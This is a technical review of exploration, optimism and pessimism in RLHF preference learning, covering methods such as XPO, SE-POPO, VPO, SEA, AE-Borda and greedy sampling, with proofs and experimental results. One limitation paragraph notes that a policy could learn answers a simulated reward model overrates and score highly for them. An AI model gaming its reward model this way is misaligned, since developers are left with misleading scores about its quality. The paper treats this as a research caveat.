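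Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration, not on how well the starting model covers them. In a problem with two answers, a dataset with equal numbers of each gives a coverage ratio of at most 2, however rarely the starting model gives one of them. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that passive exploration has.

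Xie and colleagues tested XPO in a small experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with another model in place of the raters. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. The researchers warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, so these gains could be due to chance.

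### Which answer should the new one compete against?

XPO compares an answer from the current policy with one from the starting model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* why comparing against a weak answer is a problem. Suppose the starting model's answer has a reward of 0, and the policy is trying two answers with rewards of 6 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would beat the weak answer 99.75% and 99.97% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons each, the first would lose about 2.5 times on average and the second about 0.3 times, which is barely enough to tell them apart. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

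Large gaps like these are common when a question has one right answer. They are also why the bound for XPO grows exponentially with the reward range, the difference between the best and worst possible rewards. Chen and colleagues proved that a learner can avoid this growth, which Xie and colleagues had considered intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

The SE-POPO method trains a policy in intervals. In each interval, the policy learns to beat a fixed opponent, with a bonus based on how high the win rate could be rather than how high the reward could be. The resulting policy becomes the next opponent. If the best answers beat the current opponent almost every time, a policy that comes close to their win rate must also be clearly better than that opponent. For example, a 75% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 1.1 points. The policy therefore improves by at least a fixed amount per interval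 until its opponent is nearly as good as the best policy, so the number of intervals needed is about equal to the reward range.

SE-POPO's bound on the total number of comparisons grows with the seventh power of the range. If the range doubles from 5 to 10 and nothing else changes, this bound increases 128-fold, whereas XPO's increases more than 400 million-fold. But both are upper limits, and the actual number of comparisons needed could be far lower.

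In experiments, the differences were small. After three rounds, SE-POPO beat the starting model on 73.3% of new prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for plain DPO, which has no bonus. The choice of opponent made a somewhat larger difference when Chen and colleagues tested it separately. With plain DPO, the third-round win rate was 91.2% when both answers came from the current policy and 89.4% when the starting model was the opponent. Both exploration methods also produced answers about 4% longer than plain DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, because writing longer answers is one way to make familiar ones less likely.

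Taking both answers from the current policy is not always safe either. For each way of sampling, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example in which an optimistic learner fails to make the comparison it needs.

In the first example, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0, and the starting model gives all three equally often. The learner uses VPO, an optimistic method by Cen and colleagues that measures rewards relative to a fixed baseline policy. Here the baseline mostly gives the best answer. There is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison involves only the two worse answers. The learner then has no evidence about how they compare with the baseline, so it optimistically assumes they are much better. It samples both of its next answers from that pair, and comparing them with each other doesn't correct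 the mistake. Li and Yan proved that, with at least 16% probability, this continues for ½ · exp(r_max / β) rounds, where r_max is the highest possible reward. If r_max is ten times β, that is about 11,000 rounds.

The second example uses the starting model as the opponent, as XPO does. The starting model nearly always gives an answer worth 0, while two rare answers are worth 10 and 8. Both almost always beat the common one, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better, and the learner keeps giving them equally often. With a weak KL penalty, this lowers the average value of an answer by about a point. It can last for about 11,000 rounds, though the proof guarantees only a 1/64 chance of this.

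In both examples, the learner is uncertain about one reward difference but asks raters about another. Li and Yan therefore compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure optimism relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed baseline. The policy used for comparison improves along with the learner, as in SE-POPO. They proved that the total loss over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential dependence on the reward range or on 1/β. Learning is slower when the KL penalty is strong. Halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds when β is close to 0, and eight times as many when β is 1. The proof covers only a finite list of answers to a single prompt, and the bound grows with at least the square of the number of answers. The result therefore supports comparing answers of similar quality, but is little help in estimating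 how many comparisons a language model needs.

### Bonuses that favour familiar answers

XPO is one of several methods that add an exploration bonus to the training objective. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the formula that researchers had used to justify some of these methods. The formula gives the reward model a bonus equal to V, the value of the best policy under the learned reward. This is meant to make the reward model assign high rewards wherever the comparisons allow it.

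With the usual KL penalty, the bonus has no effect on the policy. Adding ten points to every answer's reward raises V by ten but changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A constant shift in the rewards can therefore produce any bonus without favouring unfamiliar answers.

With some other penalties, the formula has the opposite of the intended effect. One example is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers instead of the policy's own. The bonus then becomes the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the starting model's answers. This average is highest when the policy matches the starting model, so the bonus pulls the policy back toward familiar answers. Li and colleagues proved that the same happens for a broad class of penalties.

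The flaw is in the general formula, but the bonuses that developers implemented often differ from it. XPO's bonus directly lowers the probability of the starting model's answers, so it still encourages exploration. Li and colleagues include it as a special case of their framework, the General Exploratory Bonus. The rarer an answer was under earlier policies, the more strongly they require the bonus to raise its probability. In practice, they use the starting model to represent those policies. Several simple functions of the policy's probability meet this condition, and developers can use them with penalties for which XPO's derivation does not work.

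But a rare answer is not necessarily an uncertain one. In the four-answer example by Zhu and colleagues, the best answer had a reliable score although raters had never compared it. A bonus for rarity would spend comparisons on it anyway. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base their bonus on past comparisons instead. They describe each pair of answers by the difference ψ between their features, which they take from the language model's last layer, and calculate

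b = γ · √(ψᵀ V_t⁻¹ ψ).

The matrix V_t records the directions that earlier comparisons covered, and γ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus has the same form as the uncertainty term that Zhu and colleagues subtract from the reward to make a policy pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues add it instead, which gives an upper confidence bound on the reward gap. The same measure of uncertainty could therefore be used both to choose queries and to make a policy pessimistic, provided the features capture what matters to raters.

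Li and colleagues tested three versions of their bonus. On ordinary prompts, the versions with a KL penalty gave Llama 3 win rates of 74.3% to 75.0%, compared with 73.1% for DPO and 72.4% for XPO. The results were clearer on a task where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained the model on the remaining 12,000. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

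| Test | DPO | DPO with a bonus (three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

This fits the theory, which predicts the largest benefit where passive exploration rarely finds a good answer. However, a program judged whether the answers were correct, so exploration could not lead to mistaken ratings. The experiments with ordinary prompts did not use human raters either.

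### Google DeepMind's experiment with informative queries

The largest reported savings come from information-seeking. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, trained a version of the Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Their 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and science, and each prompt led to one comparison. They tested four ways of collecting comparisons and learning from them:

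| Method | Pairs shown to the rater | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random samples from the starting model | After all comparisons |
| Periodic | Random samples from a recent policy | From scratch every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | The most informative pair out of 16 answers from the current policy | After every 64 comparisons |

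The online method is a form of passive exploration. The information-directed method differs from it mainly in the query rule, which needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues get this estimate from an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of one shared language model. Each member adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed network with random weights, which keeps the members' predictions different where there are few comparisons. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

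Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 members predicts the probability that the first answer will win, and the system asks raters about the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. This rule skips pairs that are a matter of taste, because the variance is zero if all members predict an even split.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about the water content of vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so the rater's choice shows which answer is right.

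Performance also tended to collapse after a number of batches of online training. The learning signal for an answer was the predicted probability that it would beat its rival, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal, which reinforced each answer slightly more or discouraged it slightly less.

Asghari and colleagues measured success as the average probability that the trained policy's answer would beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed method did as well as offline training did with 200,000. The query rule accounts for only part of this tenfold saving, because the offline method also lacked fresh samples and frequent updates. The online method had both and did much better than offline training, though not as well as the information-directed method.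 They do not report how many comparisons the query rule saved by itself.

They also predict that the saving will reach 1,000-fold, with a million comparisons doing the work of a billion. They did not measure this. They fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. With 200,000 training prompts, the offline data end at 200,000 comparisons, so the prediction extends that curve 5,000-fold. It also assumes that both methods will eventually win every comparison and will keep improving at the fitted rates. If either curve levels off earlier, the predicted saving could be very different. The tenfold saving doesn't depend on these assumptions.

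Choosing among 16 samples also cannot solve the problem of very rare answers. If the policy gives a better kind of answer once in 10,000 samples, the chance that 16 samples include one is only 0.16%. This is eight times the chance with two samples, but raters would still seldom see one. A bonus such as XPO's can help more because it changes which answers the policy produces, whereas the DeepMind method makes better use of comparisons between answers the policy already gives.

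The main limitation is that the rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, not a person. Asghari and colleagues had trained it on real human judgments, and they chose a much larger language model so that its preferences would be too complex for the smaller one to copy easily. But its choices were all drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, as the theory assumes, and its underlying rewards never changed. The same model also scored the final policies. If it overrated some kind of answer, the policy could learn to give that answer and score highly for it.

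The experiment shows that choosing informative pairs can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn the preferences of a consistent simulated rater. It did not test human raters, who may find these pairs harder to judge than ordinary ones. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as answers grow more complex, and suggest that AI systems could help, for example by giving raters a reason to prefer one answer and letting them check that reason.

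## How can one system use both rules?

Optimism and pessimism lead to opposite choices about the same uncertain answer. A developer can still follow both by showing the answer to raters now and deploying it only if their judgments support it. This works as long as showing raters a bad answer does no harm.

### Judging every choice or only the last one

Bandit theory studies learners that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, and it has two standards for judging them. The first counts every choice, so the learner tries to minimise its regret, which is the total reward it loses by not always making the best choice. The second counts only the learner's final recommendation, so it can make any number of poor choices first if they improve that recommendation.

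Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, apply both standards to language models. They define the regret of a single comparison as

regret = r(best answer) − ½ · [r(y1) + r(y2)].

If the best answer is worth 6 and the rater sees answers worth 6 and 2, the regret is 2. That regret doesn't count against a learner judged on its final recommendation, whose only loss is the cost of the rating.

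A learner judged on regret has to use one rule for both jobs, because every answer it tests is also an answer it delivers. It therefore soon cuts back on testing answers that look slightly worse than the best. In standard bandit problems, the number of these tests grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each doubling of the rounds adds the same number of tests. A good answer that lost its first few comparisons may not be tested again for a long time.

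Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, argue that RLHF usually belongs under the second standard. Developers control which prompts and answers the raters see, and they care how well the policy performs afterwards, not how good the answers shown during labelling were.

### Live users and paid raters

SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment), a method by Liu and colleagues, has a version for each standard. One is for a chatbot that sometimes asks its users to choose between two answers, both of which should be good because the users came for help. The other is for paid raters, who can read poor answers if the comparison is informative.

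Both versions use Thompson sampling, which explores by chance instead of computing an upper bound. SEA keeps an ensemble of reward models, picks one member at random and selects the answer that this member scores highest. An answer with an uncertain reward comes first under some members, so raters see it now and then. As the members come to agree, the selection settles on the best answer. The versions differ in how they choose the second answer:

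- For live users, SEA picks another member at random and takes its favourite, repeating this until the two answers differ.
- For paid raters, SEA takes the answer whose chance of beating the first one varies most across the ensemble.

In the running example with four answers, the random member ranks B first about 51% of the time, A 29%, and C and D 10% each. Both versions compare A with B most often. But if the first answer is C, the version for live users will probably pair it with A or B, while the version for paid raters pairs it with D, because the ensemble is least certain about that comparison. Paid raters would therefore compare the two weak answers, C and D, in about 20% of queries, and live users would do so in only 2%.

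Liu and colleagues tested these rules on language models that summarise online posts, with a reward model in place of the raters. They also tried a rule that always picks the most uncertain pair. The version for live users showed the best answers during training, and the pure uncertainty rule showed the worst. But the version for paid raters produced the best policy, followed by the uncertainty rule, then the version for live users. This may be partly because DPO learns little from comparing two similarly good answers.

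The version for paid raters needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons as passive exploration to reach the same win rates. XPO was slightly better than passive exploration for a model with 1 billion parameters and no better for larger ones.

These results support separating the query rule from the goal of showing good answers. They don't test pessimism, because Liu and colleagues deployed either the policy itself or Best-of-N with the ensemble's scores, and don't describe discounting for uncertainty in either case.

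### AE-Borda, step by step

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) uses an upper bound for queries and a lower bound for deployment. Its method, AE-Borda, estimates each answer's Borda value, which is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random from all possible answers to the same prompt. The answer with the highest reward also has the highest Borda value. Because this value is a probability, it has a fixed scale, unlike the reward.

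The method starts with some randomly chosen comparisons and then repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the Borda value of every answer to every prompt, with an upper and a lower bound. The estimates come from kernel ridge regression, which predicts an answer's value from the results for similar prompts and answers.
2. For each prompt, it finds the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound of any answer. It selects the prompt where the gap between these two numbers is largest.
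3. It shows a rater the answer to that prompt with the highest upper bound, together with a random answer, and records which one wins.

When the budget runs out, the method keeps the highest lower bound it ever calculated for each answer. The deployed policy gives the answer with the largest of these bounds. Using old bounds is safe because, with high probability, all of them hold at once.

Suppose there are two prompts with two candidate answers each:

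| Prompt | Answer | Estimated Borda value | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| 1 | F | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | G | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | H | 55% | 80% | 30% |

The gap is 10 points for the first prompt (75 − 65) and 30 points for the second (80 − 50), so the next query uses the second prompt and tests H. F's value is also very uncertain, but its upper bound is below E's lower bound, so learning more about F would not change the policy. If the developer stopped now, the policy would answer the second prompt with G. If further votes moved H to 65%, give or take 8 points, its lower bound of 57% would exceed G's, and the policy would switch to H.

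The two rules fit together because the gap limits how much the deployed policy can lose. If the bounds are valid, the best answer to a prompt is worth at most the highest upper bound, and the deployed answer is worth at least the highest lower bound. The query rule therefore selects the prompt where the policy could be furthest from the best answer. The gap also can't be larger than the distance between the tested answer's own bounds, which is 50 points for H. So if a large loss is possible on any prompt, the next vote is about an answer with at least that much uncertainty, and the vote reduces it.

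From this, Mehta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's loss of reward on its worst prompt is at most a constant times

(L / √T) · (B + Φ_T · √log(1/δ)).

Here T is the number of comparisons, B limits how irregular the rewards can be, and Φ_T is the most information that T observations could provide. If the values depend linearly on d known features, Φ_T grows as d · log T. Quadrupling the comparisons then halves the bound, ignoring the logarithm. A guarantee for the worst prompt is stronger than the usual one for the average prompt.

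The factor L, which converts differences in Borda value into differences in reward, can be very large because of the same difficulty that XPO has with weak opponents. If random answers have a reward of 0, the Borda values of answers with rewards of 6 and 8 differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so L must be more than 900. L can be as low as 4 when all the rewards are close together. The difficulty would be extreme for a language model, because almost any readable answer beats a random string of words.

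Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda on ten artificial reward functions, using 500 comparisons in total, the first 25 of them random. Its policy had lower median and maximum losses than the policies from two other methods. One method chose prompts and answers at random, and the other chose prompts at random but used the upper bound to choose answers. All three methods used the lower bound to choose which policy to deploy, so the experiment measures the benefit of the query rule but not how much pessimism contributed.

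The version for language models drops the pessimistic step, so the developer deploys the trained policy as it is, without using a lower bound. This version draws the opponent from the starting model and trains the policy with DPO. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary. With a language model as the rater, it generally beat random selection late in training, but Mehta and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy and could run only a few repetitions.

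### One objective with two signs

Like XPO, the VPO method by Cen and colleagues computes no confidence bounds, but it can be optimistic or pessimistic with the same objective. It fits the reward model by minimising

loss(r) − s · α · V(r),

where loss(r) measures how badly the rewards r predict the raters' choices, V(r) is the value of the best policy under those rewards, and α sets the strength of the second term. For queries, s is +1, which favours rewards that make some policy look very good. For deployment, s is −1, which favours rewards under which even the best policy looks modest. Because VPO measures rewards relative to a baseline policy, a constant shift in the rewards cannot change V.

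The same objective can train the policy directly, by minimising

DPO loss + s · α · β · average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the average is over the baseline policy's answers. With s = +1, the policy learns to make these answers less likely, much as in XPO. With s = −1, it learns to keep them likely.

In the earlier example with a familiar and an unfamiliar answer, V rose as the policy gave the unfamiliar answer more often. If no comparisons show which answer is better, the optimistic sign favours this shift, while the pessimistic sign keeps the policy close to the starting model, where V is about zero.

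Cen and colleagues show that the negative sign amounts to Zhu and colleagues' worst-case principle, but without an explicit interval. For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues prove that the optimistic version's total regret over T rounds grows as √T. The pessimistic version's loss shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons, if the comparisons cover the best policy well enough.

The experiments tested pessimism and optimism on separate tasks. On multiple-choice science questions with fixed data, DPO's accuracy fell sharply after about 1,000 training steps, but pessimistic VPO's did not. The evidence for optimism is weaker. After three rounds of fresh comparisons, optimistic VPO had a length-corrected win rate of 22.15% on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.19% for DPO. VPO scored slightly higher on a second chat benchmark, with 7.61 points against 7.46.

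A developer could use both signs, fitting the model with s = +1 before each round of queries and a final time with s = −1 before release. Cen and colleagues did not try this, and their proof for the negative sign would not directly cover it, because the proof assumes independent comparisons from a fixed policy and an optimistic learner chooses each query based on earlier results.

### Informative queries, then a pessimistic policy

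Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee for data that the learner selected itself. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner chooses comparisons by D-optimal design, an information-seeking method from the statistics of experiments, rather than by optimism. The weights that fit the data well form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and the learner picks the comparison expected to shrink the ellipsoid's volume most.

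The method also chooses which rater to ask. Each rater has a reliability c for each subject and picks the better of two answers with probability p = sigmoid(c · gap), where the gap is the difference in reward. The information from one comparison is proportional to c² · p · (1 − p), so the most reliable rater isn't always the most informative. If the gap is 3, a rater with c = 1 provides 4.6 times as much information as one with c = 2, because the more reliable rater would almost certainly choose the better answer and we would learn little from the vote about how much better it is. If the gap is 0.5, the rater with c = 2 provides 3.3 times as much information as the one with c = 1.

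After the last query, the learner deploys the policy with the highest lower bound. Liu, Shi and Sun prove that this policy's loss shrinks as 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, even though the learner chose the comparisons adaptively.

They also compared greedy and pessimistic deployment after the same kind of queries. In this simulation, the greedy policy's loss stayed constant as the number of comparisons grew, although the estimated weights became more accurate. They designed the simulation to illustrate the weakness that Zhu and colleagues had found, so it does not show how common the problem is. If the available comparisons cover every feature that matters, the estimates eventually become accurate everywhere, and greedy deployment works too. Pessimism is still needed when the pool of possible comparisons leaves out a feature that matters, because no query rule can select a comparison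 that is not in the pool.

In another simulation, the error of the estimated weights after 1,000 comparisons was 3.30 with random choices, 2.16 when the method chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons, and 1.25 when it chose both. The benefit was smaller on real human ratings of chatbot answers. A reward model trained on 5,000 selected comparisons picked answers with an average human score of about 69.7, while one trained on random comparisons picked answers with an average of 68.7 or 69.3, depending on the batch size. This test didn't evaluate pessimism, because the researchers took the answer with the highest estimated reward.

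### Separate policies in robot control

Researchers in simulated robotics had already used a separate policy for each rule. The actor-critic method is common in this field. A network called the critic estimates the long-term reward of each movement, and a policy called the actor learns to choose movements with high estimates. To avoid overestimates, many systems train two critics and use the lower estimate.

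Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, point out that this caution can prevent learning. If the lower bound has a false peak, the actor concentrates on movements near it and stops trying movements that would reveal the error. They call this pessimistic underexploration. A pessimistic language model that never deploys a good but unrated answer has a similar problem, but the robot's only source of data is its own actions.

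One solution is to keep the cautious actor as the target policy and add a second policy that only collects data. If the two critics rate a movement at 4 and 8, the lower bound is 4, and the upper bound is 8 with a multiplier of 1. The second policy starts from the target policy's average movement and shifts it in the direction that raises the upper bound. A limit δ on the KL distance between the two policies limits this shift to √(2δ) standard deviations. The target policy and both critics then learn from the stored data, still using the lower bound.

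The method scored 5,033 on Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated tasks. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a leading method at the time that explores with its target policy, scored 4,586. To isolate the effect of optimism, Ciosek and colleagues also let the exploring policy follow the lower bound. This worsened the results on Humanoid but made little or no difference on the other tasks.

Exploration is riskier here than in a labelling project, because a bad movement can end the trial. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with a safety limit. Its exploring policy is optimistic about both reward and safety costs, while its target policy is cautious about the worst outcomes. In a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one, a purely cautious learner got stuck and took neither, while the paper's method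 found the safe path. But an exploring policy that is optimistic about safety costs may underestimate a danger, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be unacceptable on a real machine.

### Where the separation leaks

Even with two policies, exploration affects the deployed one. Ciosek and colleagues note that the upper bound can influence their critics only through the stored data, but this influence can be large. The exploring policy fills the data with situations that the target policy would rarely encounter, so the networks may use much of their capacity on those situations.

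Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, counteract this by weighting the data. A situation that the target policy would meet 10% of the time but that makes up only 2% of the data gets a weight of 5. This let them remove the limit on the distance between the two policies, and their method outperformed optimistic actor-critic on four of five tasks. Without the weights, performance dropped substantially on three tasks and somewhat on the other two. Not all of the benefit comes from correcting for exploration, since adding the weights to SAC, which has no separate exploring policy, also helped on some tasks. This is probably because stored data come from older versions of the policy.

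A reward model can have the same problem if it is too simple to represent the true reward. It will then fit best the kinds of answers that raters saw most often, so thousands of comparisons between unusual answers could make it less accurate on the ordinary answers that users mostly receive. If the model can represent the true reward, the choice of queries affects only how precise its estimates are.

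Optimism affects deployment more when the same policy generates the queries and is deployed, as in XPO, the language-model version of AE-Borda, and SEA. An optimistic policy may give an unrated answer most of the time. This is useful for collecting ratings, but if deployed, the policy would give users that answer just as often.

SEA's training labels also add optimism. The policy learns from both the raters' choices and labels from randomly chosen ensemble members. This reduces the number of ratings needed and encourages the policy to propose answers that at least one member scores highly. In the running example, a random member scores C above A about 16% of the time, although C's mean reward is three points lower. Training on such labels makes the policy more likely to produce C because C's reward is uncertain, whereas a pessimistic rule would make it less likely to do so.

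The two rules can share errors even if the developer trains separate models for them, because those models may share weights. SEA's reward models are small networks on top of one frozen language model. Freezing it prevents updates to one ensemble member from changing the others. But if the frozen model doesn't represent some difference between answers, no member can learn it, and both the upper and the lower bound will be wrong in the same way.

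A developer can partly close the leak by keeping the ratings, discarding the exploring policy, and training a new policy from the original model on a pessimistic reward. This requires another training run, and the exploratory data still shape the reward model. The Google DeepMind system in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses uncertainty to choose queries but not to train the policy, which learns from the estimated reward alone.

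### Testing the rules together

None of the papers reviewed here tests several query rules and several deployment rules in all combinations, with pessimism among them. Each varies one side or leaves pessimism out:

| Method | Query rules compared | Deployment rules compared |
|---|---|---|
| AE-Borda (artificial rewards) | Random, partly optimistic, full method | Pessimistic only |
| SEA | Passive, active | Policy alone, Best-of-N |
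| Dual active learning (simulation) | Informative only | Greedy, pessimistic |
| VPO | Optimistic or no bonus, with fresh data | Pessimistic or ordinary, with fixed data |
| Optimistic actor-critic | Upper bound, lower bound | Pessimistic only |

The benefits of the two rules may not add up. Good queries remove uncertainty, so they could leave pessimism with little to correct. But exploration can lead the policy to new kinds of answers that raters have barely judged, which would make pessimism more useful than it is with passively collected comparisons. A basic test would need four policies, one for each pairing of passive or exploratory comparisons with greedy or pessimistic rewards. It would use the same number of ratings for each policy and an independent standard of quality.

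## Are the two rules needed when the policy stays close to its starting model?

Both rules need an estimate of uncertainty, which for a large network takes a lot of computation and is often unreliable. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a developer who uses KL regularization doesn't need one. Their learner fits a model to the comparisons, trains the policy on the model's estimates with a KL penalty, and repeats. It never adjusts these estimates for uncertainty, yet its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best achievable objective. Earlier work had reached these rates only with optimism or pessimism.

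### How the penalty replaces the confidence bounds

The proof starts from the formula for the best policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(η · r(y)), where η = 1/β. Wu and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so exp(η · r(y)) lies between 1 and exp(η). The sum that normalises the probabilities lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

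exp(−η) ≤ π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(η)

for every answer and every possible reward function. If η is 1 and the starting model gives an answer 10% of the time, the best policy gives it between 3.7% and 27% of the time, whatever the true rewards are. Ordinary samples from the starting model therefore already include the answers that the best policy would often give.

The penalty also makes small errors cheaper. Without it, a small error in the rewards can switch the policy from one answer to another, and the loss is proportional to the error. With it, the same error only shifts the probabilities a little. The objective is flat near its maximum, so the loss grows with the square of the error:

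loss ≤ η · average of (estimated reward − true reward)².

The average is over the answers of a policy between the learned one and the best one. Errors of 0.1 cause a loss of at most 0.01 · η. Statistical errors usually shrink as 1/√n, so the loss in each round shrinks as 1/n and the total loss grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Comparisons keep the error small on the answers the learner has sampled. Any two candidate policies differ by at most a factor of exp(2η) in how often they give any given answer, so the error is also limited on the answers of every other candidate.

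The result also holds without the Bradley-Terry formula, even for raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no reward function can explain. In that case, Wu and colleagues judge a policy by how well it does against its strongest opponent. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves similar guarantees without pessimism for learning two-player games from fixed data.

### What a weak penalty costs

The theorem's regret bound gets weaker as η grows. Wu and colleagues state a factor of exp(η) in the bound, and their detailed proof for Bradley-Terry raters gives η · exp(2η). The last column of this table shows how often the best policy would give an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, if that answer has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0.

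| η | β | exp(η) | η · exp(2η) | Best policy's use of the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 110,000 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 4.9 billion | 99.6% |

With η equal to 1, the guarantee is strong, but training can achieve little. Regret is measured against the best policy under the penalty, and even that policy rarely gives the good answer. With η equal to 10, training can produce a policy that usually gives the good answer, but the bound is too large to be informative. The exponent depends on the reward range divided by β, so a range of ten points with β equal to 1 is as difficult as the case in the last row.

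Optimism has a much better guarantee when the penalty is weak. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for an optimistic learner that grows with η instead of exp(η), though their learner observes rewards directly. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary for greedy choice. Some exponential growth is probably unavoidable for greedy choice, since Xie and colleagues proved that repeated DPO, which closely resembles the greedy learner, can stall for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with η.

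*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) finds that its greedy bound is better than the optimistic one when exp(2η) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension measures how often reward functions that fit all earlier data can still disagree about a new answer, and it can be large for a flexible model. After T = 5,000 rounds, exp(2η) · log T is about 63 if η is 1 and about 188,000 if η is 5.

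A better upper bound doesn't prove that a method is better, so Wang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions. They varied η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy choice had much lower regret when η was small or moderate, and optimism had lower regret when η was large. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, with η equal to 1, greedy choice was slightly worse than optimism. Neither group tested a language model, but in their simulations either method could do better under a strong penalty, perhaps depending on the problem and the size of the bonus.

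The theorem also assumes that the true preference model is among the candidates the learner considers. If raters make a systematic error, this assumption fails and the learner converges on the wrong preferences. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift toward those preferences, but again only by a factor of exp(η).

### When greedy choice fails on fixed data

Zhu and colleagues described a greedy policy that more data cannot fix. Their example has no KL penalty, so the best policy always gives the best answer, however rare that answer is under the starting model. The ratio of the answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model therefore has no limit, and errors on rare answers can make the greedy policy lose the full difference in reward.

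Adding a penalty to their example shows what the new theorem guarantees. Its offline bound is multiplied by a coverage ratio, which compares how often the starting model gives each answer with how often that answer appears in the data. There, the best answer appears in no comparison and the second-best in only one. If the starting model gives these answers regularly, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If it almost never gives them, the best policy under a strong penalty almost never gives them either. Greedy choice then does well by the theorem's measure only because it is compared with that policy, which is nearly as bad.

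Greedy choice can fail even when the data come from the starting model and training uses a KL penalty. Liu (2026) proves this in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, with an example in which the learner observes the results of its choices directly. In a simplified version, the starting model gives one common answer half the time and one of 1,000 equally likely rare answers the other half. The common answer succeeds 75% of the time, and each rare answer 50%.

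After 1,000 trials, about 170 of the rare answers have a perfect record, mostly from a single trial, so the greedy estimate ranks them above the common answer. If η is 20, the greedy policy gives one of these lucky answers about 96% of the time, and its success rate falls to about 51%. If η is 1, it gives one only 14% of the time. A pessimistic rule heavily discounts a record of one trial, so it keeps the common answer.

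Liu's proof needs η to be at least about 35 and lets the number of rare answers grow with the dataset. The problem could also occur with language models, which can produce an enormous number of rare answers, although a reward model can partly judge a rare answer by how much it resembles others. Liu doesn't know whether pessimism is ever necessary under a strong penalty. In one of Liu's simulations with a strong penalty, the greedy policy lost less than two pessimistic ones, but the simulation didn't test that question.

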